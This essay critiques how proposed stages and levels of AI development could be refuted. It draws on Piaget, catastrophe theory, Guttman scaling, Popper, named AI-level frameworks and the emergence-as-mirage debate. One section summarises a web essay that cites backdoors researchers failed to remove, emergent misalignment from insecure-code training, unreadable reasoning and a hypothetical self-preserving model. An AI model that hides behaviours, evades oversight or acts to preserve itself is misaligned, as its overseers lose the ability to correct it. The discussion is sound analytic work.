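Suppose 60% of children have ability A and 60% have ability B. If the test for A is lenient, with f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, then 62% will pass it. If the test for B is strict, with f = 0.05 and m = 0.3, only 44% will pass. A researcher who compared the pass rates would wrongly conclude that A comes first.

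People on either side of a dispute can use this to dismiss results they don't like. Brainerd thought strict tests used by Piaget's school in Geneva were hiding certain sequences, while a critic thought more lenient North American tests were creating them. Brainerd doubted that children's test results could settle the matter. He was probably too pessimistic about tests that are hard to pass by luck, such as three-digit sums, where f is close to zero. The other error is harder to rule out, because a better prompt may reveal an ability that seemed to be missing.

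### Signs of a real transition

Researchers can also look for stages by studying how a change happens. Water heats gradually but boils at a particular temperature, and van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, proposed looking for similar changes in children. They used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that jump from one state to another when conditions change smoothly.

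The simplest model they consider is the cusp. A behaviour Z depends on two conditions, X and Y, and settles at a value where

Z³ − YZ − X = 0.

If Y is 0, Z is the cube root of X, so it moves smoothly as X changes. If Y is 3 and X rises slowly from −3, Z stays low until X reaches 2, and then it jumps from −1 to 2. If X then falls again, Z stays high until X reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. When X is between −2 and 2, Z can be either high or low, depending on where it started. A third solution lies between these two, but it is unstable, like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

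A system with a jump of this kind should also show other signs. Van der Maas and Molenaar take eight from the physicist Robert Gilmore and relate them to tests of children.

| Sign | What it would look like in data |
|---|---|
| Bimodality | The scores of many children form two clusters, one low and one high |
| Inaccessibility | Very few children have scores in between, and they don't stay there |
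| Sudden jump | One child, tested often, goes from a low score to a high one between neighbouring sessions |
| Hysteresis | The score jumps up at one value of the controlling condition and drops back at a lower value |
| Divergence | Two children who start out almost alike end up far apart as a second condition changes |
| Divergence of linear response | Near the transition, a little help or interference changes the score a lot |
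| Critical slowing down | Near the transition, the child takes longer to settle after such a disturbance |
| Anomalous variance | Near the transition, the child's answers become inconsistent, or gestures contradict words |

The first five signs occur while the system is in transition. The last three can occur beforehand, so they could serve as advance warning.

The best evidence in 1992 was for bimodality. In 1970 the psychologist Peter Bentler gave a conservation test to 560 children aged four to eight, and most of them scored either very low or very high. Bentler took this as evidence against stages, because Piaget had distinguished children who conserve, children who do not and children in between, which led Bentler to expect three clusters. Van der Maas and Molenaar took the same scores as evidence for stages. They argued that children in transition have no stable way of answering and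 so should not form a cluster of their own. Their reading follows from the mathematics, but they reached it after the data were in, so the result counts for less than it would have if the theory's supporters had predicted two clusters beforehand.

Even a clear gap between two clusters is not enough to show a jump, because if all children improve continuously but very quickly at around the same point, a single round of testing will catch few of them halfway. Van der Maas and Molenaar distinguish this kind of acceleration from a real jump, and argue that only a jump would produce the other signs. They also exclude jumps that have sudden causes, which do not show that thinking was reorganised from within. For example, a child's scores may leap because the child has just started school, and a model's scores may leap because a developer added a million worked sums halfway through training.

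Hysteresis would be particularly good evidence. Suppose a child who doesn't yet conserve weight watches an adult roll a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage. The child first says that the clay is getting heavier because it is longer, then that it is getting lighter because it is thinner. If the adult then rolls the clay back up, hysteresis would make the child switch back at a different thickness than before. This example shows the pattern to look for, but the switch is between two wrong answers, so it would not mark a new stage.

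To look for hysteresis in the arrival of a new ability, a researcher has to increase the controlling condition and then decrease it. Age can't be used for this because it can't be reversed. Short-term memory is a better candidate in theory, but it is hard to raise and lower at will. Artificial networks are easier to manipulate, and van der Maas and Molenaar mention that researchers had already found hysteresis in some simple ones. Failing to find hysteresis would prove little, however, because some systems jump as soon as the new state becomes the more stable one, so they jump at the same point in both directions.

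By 1992 different studies had found several of these signs in children, but researchers had seldom looked for them together. Jansen and van der Maas (2001) reported evidence of a real transition between two rules that children use to predict which way a balance scale will tip. This change is much narrower than Piaget's stages, which are supposed to affect a child's thinking about number, weight, space and logic at once.

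### Guttman scales

People who propose a list of stages often have only one round of test results for each system, so they can't look for jumps, but they can still check whether the results fit an order. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised a method for this in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, any system that has a later property also has all the earlier ones, so you can work out which properties a system has from how many it has. With four properties there are 16 possible patterns, and only five fit: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, where 1 means that the property is present.

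Suppose a researcher tests ten AI systems for properties A to D and gets these results.

| Pattern (A, B, C, D) | Number of systems | Nearest perfect pattern | Errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 2 | 1110 | 0 |
| 1100 | 5 | 1100 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1000 or 1110 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1 | 0000 or 1100 | 1 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1000 | 1 |

There are 40 entries (ten systems with four properties each), and changing three of them would make every pattern perfect. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 3/40 = 0.925. The usual standard is 0.90, so the list seems to pass.

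But most of that score comes from how common each property is. Nine systems have A, eight have B, three have C and one has D. Someone who knew only this could guess that every system has A and B and that none has C or D. The guess would be right for 9 + 8 + 7 + 9 = 33 of the 40 entries, or 0.825, without any information about which properties go together. The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the scale covers:

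(0.925 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 0.57.

The usual standard for this coefficient is 0.60, so the list narrowly fails.

The result also depends on how the researcher counts errors. Some researchers compare each system with the perfect pattern that has the same number of properties. The system with 1010 has two properties, so they compare it with 1100 and find two errors. The other two irregular systems have two errors each, and the total of six lowers reproducibility to 0.85 and scalability to 0.14.

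If the four properties were unrelated but had the same pass rates, ten systems would produce about two errors on average under the first way of counting. The real data have three, so they fit the proposed order no better than unrelated properties would. The score of 0.925 is high only because nearly every system has A and B and hardly any has D.

Even a perfect Guttman scale would not show that stages exist. Anyone who can jump over a bar at 150 centimetres can also clear 140 and 130, so the heights form a Guttman scale, but jumping ability varies continuously rather than in stages. Tasks of increasing difficulty generally form a scale if they draw on the same ability. Two-digit, three-digit and four-digit sums would probably form one in language models, and so might tests of arithmetic, introspection and self-awareness if each happened to be harder than the last.

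Scaling is still useful despite this objection, though it is better at refuting an order than at establishing stages. If many systems have C without B, for example, and the tests are sound, then B is not a prerequisite for C. Fischer recommended this kind of analysis to his colleagues because it is stricter than comparing the average ages at which children pass each test, and he noted that several of Piaget's sequences had failed it.

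### Six ways to escape refutation

The way an author words or defends a list of stages can also make it impossible to refute. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, gave an example of this problem in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both actions by saying that the man felt inferior and needed to prove his courage. Adler's followers saw this as a strength of his theory, but Popper saw it as a weakness, because a theory that fits everything people might do can't be used to predict what they will do.

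A list of stages can end up in this position in at least six ways, and the dispute over Piaget includes examples of most of them.

1. The order is true by definition. Piaget claimed that children can't conserve quantity until they understand compensation, which means seeing that a glass's narrowness makes up for the height of the water. Some children gave the right answer about conservation, but when he asked them to pour equal amounts into a wide glass and a narrow one, they filled both to the same level. Piaget called their correct answers "pseudoconservation". Markman objected that if real conservation includes passing the pouring test, his claim can never be false.

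2. No result counts as a failure. In defending Piaget, Epstein explained that an ability may appear early because an experimenter was clever enough to draw it out, and late because the child lacked experience. Each explanation may be right in some cases. If a defender can use either one at any time, however, no age of onset could count against the theory.

3. The author adds stages afterwards. If a system falls between two stages, the author can insert a transitional one, and if a system goes beyond the last stage, there is always room for another. Patricia Arlin proposed a fifth Piagetian stage in 1975. There is nothing wrong with adding a stage, but the observations that suggested it can't also serve as its test.

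4. The author blames every failure on poor elicitation, meaning that the system has the property but the test didn't bring it out. Flavell later concluded that development might look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look". In his case this was more than an excuse, because he suggested some places, such as everyday thinking as opposed to formal tests. The excuse is especially tempting with language models, since better prompts often do reveal hidden abilities.

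5. The unit of study is undefined. In child psychology it is obviously the child. If a list of AI stages doesn't specify the setup it applies to, and a model fails the test for the second stage, a defender can point to the same model with a memory attached, or to another conversation in which it did better.

6. There is no time limit. "Every system will eventually reach stage four" can't be false on any particular date. Epstein cites a finding that fewer than half of adults, even in developed countries, show formal operations. Someone who believes that everyone gets there could always reply that the rest need more time.

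Defenders of the same list can use several of these escapes at once. This is why Markman worried about the horizontal décalage. If someone found children who conserve without the mental operations that conservation supposedly requires, the finding would seem to refute Piaget. But a defender could call it one more décalage, and nobody had stated when that reply was allowed.

### When a repair is legitimate

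One bad result is not always a reason to give up a theory, because the fault may lie elsewhere. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He worked out where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity.

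Both of these repairs were legitimate, including the one that failed, because Le Verrier's proposals gave observers something new to look for. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this the main test. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its repairs only explain results that others have already found.

The psychologist Paul Meehl added that whether this kind of defence is reasonable depends on the theory's record. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the theory, the measuring instrument or the way the experiment was run. Meehl thought it reasonable to suspect the instrument first if the theory had already made successful predictions that would otherwise have been very surprising. There is much less reason to defend a theory with no such record.

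We can roughly judge a predicted list of stages by how likely its order was to be right by chance. Three properties can appear in six different orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of being right. Six properties can appear in 720 orders, so a correct prediction would be far more impressive. These odds apply only if the order isn't obvious in advance. Predicting that models will add two-digit numbers before ten-digit ones deserves little credit.

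Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a member of Piaget's group in Geneva, described a good example of a repair in her reply to Brainerd. Critics had pointed out that some seven-year-olds can do things that belong to a later stage, such as learning to balance a scale by multiplying weight by distance. She argued that seven-year-olds understand this method differently from twelve-year-olds. Experimenters gave both groups a scale whose pivot was off-centre, and both could balance it. When asked to add two more weights, the seven-year-olds put identical weights on the two ends, as if the pivot were in the middle, but the twelve-year-olds did not. Her defence would have failed if the younger children had done as well as the older ones.

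An author who wants to repair a list of AI stages should accept a similar risk. Suppose the list puts adding before checking, but one model can find mistakes in sums and can't add. The author suspects that the prompt for the adding test was confusing and writes a clearer one. This suspicion is reasonable, but the author should record the original prediction as a failure and then give the new prompt to every model in the study, including those that fitted the list. The author should also give every model a clearer prompt for the checking test, since the original may have been confusing too. If more models can then check sums but not add, the evidence against the list will be stronger than it was before the repair.

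## Proposed levels and stages of AI and what would refute them

Most people who publish a list of AI levels or stages explain what would show that a system has not reached one, but far fewer explain what would show that the list itself is wrong. The difference is easy to miss because authors call both kinds of claim testable. However, a level is only a convention, so no system's result can refute it.

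### Comparing systems with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) is the Google DeepMind paper that proposed the "Levels of AGI" scheme mentioned earlier. The scheme rates systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. Level 0 is software without AI. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

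"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. It rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at one task. In September 2023 it rated ChatGPT as only Emerging AGI, because ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. The paper's 2025 revision kept those ratings.

"Levels of AGI" says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. But it also says that a qualifying system will probably fail some tasks, as people do, and it doesn't specify what share the system must pass. It doesn't propose a benchmark either because, it says, choosing the tasks requires a wider range of people. Two researchers who agree about every test result could therefore put the same model on different levels.

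The levels have a fixed order only by definition, since a system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. A system could skip the Competent level by going from Emerging to Expert between one release and the next. Morris and colleagues don't assume that skills arrive in a fixed order either. They warn that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous.

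*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a profile of ten faculties instead of a single level. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats. Morris and colleagues instead compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. The two comparisons can give different results, since a model could draft a contract better than the median adult but much worse than the median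 lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues claim no order among the faculties, but they hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of them will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. The hypothesis would be wrong about attention if a system did badly on every attention test but could still do every real-world task that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

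Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another profile in 2025. According to Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and compares systems with well-educated adults. A severe weakness in one core ability, such as long-term memory, cannot be offset by strength in another. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including this one, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. This objection concerns coverage and measurement. A profile doesn't put abilities in an order that anyone could dispute.

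### Scales with numbers

Chojecki wanted something stricter than what he calls "narrative ladders". He named his scale after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. It runs from AAI-0, which is scripted office automation, to AAI-4, full AGI. Each system gets a score between 0 and 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use and self-revision. An index combines the scores x with weights w that add up to W:

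C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W).

This is a geometric mean, so one weak axis lowers the result a lot. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.72, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.82. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero.

Chojecki also measures self-improvement, as the gain in the index per unit of resources spent. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep at least 80% of its index for seven days while testers change the software around it and no human repairs it. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool. These are good tests because a system can clearly fail them. But a failure shows only that the system does not belong on that level, not that the scale is wrong.

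The scale has two problems of its own. AAI-1 requires that a system never revise itself, while AAI-2 requires self-revision and seven days of stable performance, so a system that revises itself and breaks down on the third day fits neither level. The index also can't exceed 1, so no system can keep improving at a fixed rate. If the required rate were 0.01 per unit of resources, a system at 0.95 could sustain it for only five more units. It would then fail the AAI-4 requirement of sustained improvement because it had reached the maximum score. Chojecki notes that gains shrink near the ceiling and suggests also measuring them in log-odds, but his level requirements use the original measure.

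Chojecki presents his claim about development as a theorem. It states that an AAI-3 system that improves fast enough will eventually become superintelligent. An AAI-3 system that stalled would not refute the theorem, because that system would not have improved fast enough. Chojecki's experiments are synthetic, so it remains open whether real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, uses a simpler measure: the number of hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses, such as how quickly a model adjusts during training. Kriuk describes four stages: narrow systems with many hyperparameters, automated systems that tune them but introduce others, adaptive systems that have none, and general systems that also form their own goals. Kriuk calls the definition of the adaptive stage falsifiable because hyperparameters can be counted. Counting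 them can refute the claim that a particular system is adaptive, but it can't refute the definition. Kriuk also claims that adaptive systems are the path to general intelligence, which would be refuted if someone built a general system that still had many human-set hyperparameters.

### Eras of a field and stages of waking up

In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, and the current era into four epochs. They borrow from punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. Their eras describe the whole field, so no single system passes through them. The history of AI has also happened only once, so nobody can check whether it would follow the same order again.

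The paper calls this taxonomy "descriptive" and adds mathematics to "generate testable predictions". It defines a transition as a moment when the entropy of AI use, a measure of how evenly use is spread across systems, rises faster than a critical rate. It leaves full calibration to future work, yet already states that the launch of ChatGPT "dramatically exceeded" that rate.

The formula would also miss some obvious transitions. Suppose ten systems each have a tenth of all use, and then one grows to 91% while the others fall to 1% each. Entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.50, so this is not a transition under the definition.

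Baciak and colleagues' best data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. They take this as evidence for punctuated equilibrium, but that theory predicts long flat periods with jumps between them. These figures show steady growth that became faster. The change came five months before the release of OpenAI's o1 model, which they use to mark the start of the fourth epoch. Unless they say in advance how close to a boundary such a change must fall, a change at almost any date could count as support.

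They also predict that the next transition will come from a better-organised group of specialised models rather than from a larger model. This prediction could be refuted, but only if someone first defines what counts as a transition.

The web essay *How AI Wakes Up*, which is more informal, lists eleven stages by which AI systems develop "something that looks like self-awareness": the Seed, the Root System, the Leaves, Phototropism, the Mirror, the Immune System, Contamination, the Arms Race, Acceleration, the Neuralese Wall and Control Inversion. The first three describe how developers build models and make them larger. The next five mostly summarise tests on various models. The last three are forecasts, including that AI will speed up AI research and that models will reason in a form people can't read.

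The proposed stages draw on different models and experiments rather than following one system as it develops. The Root System is based on a comparison of separate models of different sizes. Contamination is based on an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, after which it behaved badly in unrelated conversations. For the Arms Race, researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and failed to remove them. A model that nobody treats in these ways would skip both Contamination and the Arms Race. The order of the stages is also doubtful where it can be checked. The author places the Mirror, in which a model learns about itself from text on the internet, two stages after post-training, but models read that text in pre-training, which comes before post-training.

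The author is open about trying to work out what to think of other people's research, and names no observation that would count against the list. Part of the list could still become a theory. For example, one could predict that no model will act to preserve itself (the Immune System) until it can answer questions about itself (the Mirror), and then look for a model that acts to preserve itself but can't answer such questions.

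### Twelve requirements for general intelligence

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve properties as prerequisites for human-level general intelligence, but claims no order among them. For example, the system must start without knowledge of its environment, keep a permanent trace of every input, eventually run out of capacity to learn, recognise a familiar sequence that contains an error, and never slow down as its experience grows.

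His tests use no language. The system receives ten bits at a time and has to predict the next ten. In the generalisation test, it receives patterns that move one place to the right at each step and then vanish. It is then given a new pattern, 0001001000, and must predict 0000100100. An untrained copy must fail to make this prediction. The tests that use random inputs run 5,000 times, and one mistake is enough to fail. A system that is right 99.9% of the time would pass such a test less than 1% of the time.

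When Šprogar tested a small neural network that learned continuously from its inputs, the tests revealed two weaknesses. After a long history of random inputs, the network could lose the ability to learn sequences of only two inputs, and it never learned the rule about moving patterns.

Passing proves much less, as Šprogar himself showed. He built a learner from ordinary components and tuned it until it passed all twelve tests, though he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. He does not count it as a refutation, because the tests only approximate the requirements and he built the learner with the tests in mind. His reply is fair, since the learner had a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts. That preference arguably violates the requirement to start without knowledge, and no test can detect it because every copy of the learner has it. But the tests have been public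 since April 2025, so he could give the same reply to almost anyone whose unintelligent system passes.

Šprogar is also mistaken about what would refute his hypothesis. He says it would fail if someone found a non-intelligent system that met all twelve requirements. That would show only that the requirements are not sufficient for intelligence, which he already accepts. A general intelligence that failed to meet one of the requirements would refute the hypothesis, because he claims that all twelve are necessary.

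However, Šprogar also holds that failing a single requirement is enough to rule out AGI. Language models fail the requirement to start without knowledge, because developers pre-train them. If a language model one day did everything people can do, he could conclude either that the requirement was wrong or that the model was not generally intelligent. To make his claim refutable, he would have to choose an independent measure of general intelligence beforehand, but he thinks a universally accepted definition is unlikely.

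Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, but they don't fit the requirements neatly. Adults bring a lifetime of knowledge to any test, so Šprogar suggests that people meet the requirement of starting without knowledge only when the cortex begins to develop. He also acknowledges that nothing with a fixed amount of memory can keep a permanent trace of every input, and treats that requirement as an idealisation.

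### Constraints on general intelligence and their predictions

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints, or properties that any general intelligence must have. Bakshi discusses six in detail, including symbol grounding (connecting internal symbols to the things they stand for), institutional intelligence (taking part in rule-governed institutions) and incentive compatibility (dealing with people who have private information and different interests).

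Bakshi arranges these six constraints as a ladder, but they are not stages that a system passes through in order. He argues that progress on one constraint does not carry over to the next because they belong to different levels of description. He bases this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that one can't reduce a science such as economics to physics. For instance, money can be coins, paper or database entries, so no physical description picks out all money and nothing else. Bakshi therefore treats each constraint as a prerequisite for general intelligence, but not for the other constraints.

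Some of these prerequisites are close to true by definition. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain. Markets and contracts are domains, so a system that can't reason about incentives in them fails the definition. His criteria exclude properties that humans merely happen to have, but applying the criteria requires a judgement about what other general intelligences would need. That judgement can't be checked because, as he acknowledges, humans are the only available example.

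Bakshi makes five predictions and gives a result that would count against each. A separate table gives the numerical thresholds, so a word like "strongly" in a prediction is not in itself a weakness. The first four predictions show how much the choice of test matters.

One prediction is that progress on symbol grounding will not transfer to causal reasoning. A strong correlation between scores on the two across families of leading models would refute it. This is specific enough to test, but the scores could correlate just because newer and larger models tend to do better at everything. Bakshi recognizes this problem and accepts only evidence from model families that differ in the relevant way, but there may be few of those. With six families, unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.8 or below -0.8 about one time in twenty. A defender could also dismiss an unfavorable result by saying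 that the families were too similar, unless Bakshi named the acceptable ones in advance. A better test would be to improve grounding in one model and see whether its causal reasoning improved.

He also predicts that cultural transmission (learning from others and passing knowledge on) and institutional intelligence will correlate more strongly with each other than either does with causal reasoning. This is a better prediction, because general improvement should raise all three correlations. But noisy tests lower correlations. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 for every pair, and 90% of the variation in the two social scores is real but only 50% of the variation in the causal score is. The social scores would then correlate at 0.72 with each other and at about 0.54 with the causal score, so the prediction would seem to succeed despite being false.

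The easiest of the four claims to refute is that no single architectural advance will bring proportional gains on both embodied tasks, such as controlling a robot, and ordinary reasoning tasks within one model generation. One release that achieved both gains with the same weights and no special training would refute it. But the researcher has to decide what "proportional" means. If an embodied score rises from 20 to 40 and a reasoning score from 80 to 90, the embodied score has gained twice as many points, but the model has halved its reasoning errors and cut its embodied errors by only a quarter. A new release also usually differs in data and size, not just architecture, so a defender could say the architecture did not cause the gains.

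Bakshi predicts that systems trained with incentive-compatible objectives will coordinate better than systems of equal scale trained without them. Researchers could test this by training both kinds and comparing them, and the prediction could easily fail. Success would show that such training helps, but Bakshi also claims that the structure is necessary. A system that coordinated well without that structure would be stronger evidence against him.

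Bakshi adds that the predictions apply to any future benchmark of similar difficulty and coverage. This makes sense because models soon master existing benchmarks, but it also lets a defender of the predictions reject an unfavorable result and wait for a better test.

Even if Bakshi's predictions clearly failed, his main thesis might still be true. Height and weight correlate, although they are different properties and neither fully explains the other. Similarly, grounding and causal reasoning could improve together even if neither can be reduced to the other. The predictions therefore test whether progress transfers more than they test whether the constraints are distinct in Fodor's sense.

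### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Entries | Measurement | Order or prerequisite | What the authors say would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Six performance levels, for narrow and general systems | Percentiles of skilled adults; no benchmark yet | Metacognition needed for generality; higher levels "unlock" autonomy | For a rating: ordinary human tasks that the system fails |
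| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | Private tasks and a sample of adults | No order; a weak faculty should limit real-world performance | For a claim of human-level generality: one weak faculty |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human cognitive abilities | Norms for well-educated adults | No sequence; all core abilities needed | For a claim of AGI: one severe deficit |
| Chojecki | AAI-0 to AAI-4 | Ten scores, rate of self-improvement, stability tests | AAI-3 leads to superintelligence under certain conditions | For a rating: a missed threshold or failed test |
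| Kriuk | Narrow, automated, adaptive, general | Number of human-set hyperparameters | Adaptive systems are the road to general ones | For a claim of adaptivity: hyperparameters that a person must set |
| Baciak and colleagues | Five eras, four recent epochs | Turning points; rate of change in entropy | Historical sequence of the field | Tests proposed, but full calibration still to come |
| *How AI Wakes Up* | Eleven stages | Assorted findings and forecasts | Numbered sequence | Nothing |
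| Šprogar | Twelve requirements | One pass-or-fail test for each | All needed for AGI; no order | A non-intelligent system that meets all twelve |
| Bakshi | 23 constraints | Benchmarks for each prediction | All needed for general intelligence; no transfer between levels | A stated result for each of five predictions |

### Judging a classification by its usefulness

A defender of a set of levels may reply that levels are conventions, so people should judge them only by their usefulness. Robert Nickerson and colleagues, who developed a widely used method for building taxonomies, set out five criteria for usefulness. A taxonomy should be concise enough to remember, robust enough to separate cases that differ, comprehensive enough to include every case, extendible when new cases appear, and explanatory, meaning its categories help people understand the things in them. The builder should also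 decide at the start who will use the taxonomy and for what. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) used these five criteria in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* to classify nine protocols by which AI agents exchange messages.

This is a good defence of Morris and colleagues. Their levels are easy to remember, and they distinguish two things that people often confuse, being very good at one task and being fairly good at many. But a classification can still be criticised on other grounds. Chojecki's scale is not comprehensive, because it has no place for the system that revises itself and breaks down on the third day. The levels of Morris and colleagues will be hard to use for regulation until there is a benchmark that puts the same model on the same level every time.

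The defence fails when an author makes a claim about development. A classification should have a place for every possible system, but a theory of development has to predict that some kinds of system will never appear. A classification should also gain a new category when something doesn't fit, but adding a stage to a theory for every system that doesn't fit is one of the escapes from refutation described earlier.

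Percentile bands are a convention, and calling them "stages" adds a claim about development. Burnell and colleagues do this when they describe the levels of Morris and colleagues as "a series of important stages on the path toward general intelligence". In their next sentence, they say that the same framework treats intelligence as continuous.

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks, "key prerequisites" for generality. This claim follows from their definition of a general system as one that can do a wide range of tasks "including metacognitive tasks", so no evidence could refute it, even though it sounds like a discovery about how AI develops.

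Morris and colleagues make a more substantial claim about autonomy. They expect higher capability to "unlock" more independent ways of using AI, and say that fully autonomous agents will probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Early in 2026, Baciak and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made an average of about 21 tool calls per task without human intervention. We can't tell whether this counts against the prediction, because there is no agreed way to rate the underlying model. For Morris and colleagues, full autonomy also requires an agent to act as people intend without constant oversight and consult them when appropriate. An agent that runs unsupervised and causes damage would therefore not count as an exception, although a safety reviewer would most want to know about that case. Morris and colleagues could make the claim testable by rating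 models on an agreed benchmark, recording how much independence operators actually give them, and counting failures as well as successes.

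## Evidence from models of different sizes

Most claims of emergence in AI rest on curves that plot test scores against model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for sizes at which scores rise sharply. Someone proposing a list of stages could use the same curves to rank properties by the size at which each first appears.

Critics doubt these curves for two main reasons. The choice of metric can create a jump, and a curve usually includes only one trained model at each size, so part of its shape may be due to chance.

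### Two formulas for a jump

The developers of BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, introduced two measures of a curve's shape. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them. List the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and call each difference between neighbours a step. Let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Then

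linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps).

Suppose five models score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 82%. R is 80, the steps are 2, 1, 2 and 75, and their squares are 4, 1, 4 and 5,625. The mean of the squares is about 1,409, and its square root is about 37.5, so linearity is 80 / 37.5, or about 2.1. The median of the squares is 4, and its square root is 2, so breakthroughness is 80 / 2, or 40. Breakthroughness is much higher than linearity because the one large step raises the mean but not the median.

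| Curve | Scores (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 2, 4, 5, 7, 82 | 2.1 | 40 |
| Steady rise | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 | 4 | 4 |
| The jump again, with three more sizes tested | 2, 4, 5, 7, 25, 44, 63, 82 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The last row contains the same five models as the first, plus three more with sizes between the fourth and the fifth. Adding these three reduces breakthroughness from 40 to 4.4. Neither formula accounts for the distance between sizes, so a wide gap in the series can look like a sudden change in the models.

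Breakthroughness can also be misleading when most scores are the same. If five models score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5%, the median step is zero and breakthroughness is infinite, although the largest model still fails nearly every question. The formula is useful for choosing which curves to examine more closely, but a high value doesn't establish that anything emerged.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the scoring. They start from the fact that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss is a measure of error in predicting text: for a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Suppose a model with N parameters has an average loss of (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. Its probability of getting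 one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly with N. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens, that the tester gives credit only if all of them are right, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The model's accuracy is p^k, while the average number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
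|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes and raises accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two mistakes but raises accuracy by 32 points. A chart of accuracy therefore makes the model seem to have gained a new ability, even though the number of wrong tokens fell by the same amount each time.

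A short test makes the illusion stronger. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it appears unable to do the task at all. Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. For example, a model that forgets to carry may get several digits wrong at once, which affects how steep the curve should be. If mistakes always came all together or not at all, accuracy would equal p, and the metric would add no jump. Real tasks fall somewhere between that case and full independence, so the formula shows that a smooth improvement can look sudden, but not how sudden it should look in any given case.

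### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on long answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length, roughly in line with p^k.

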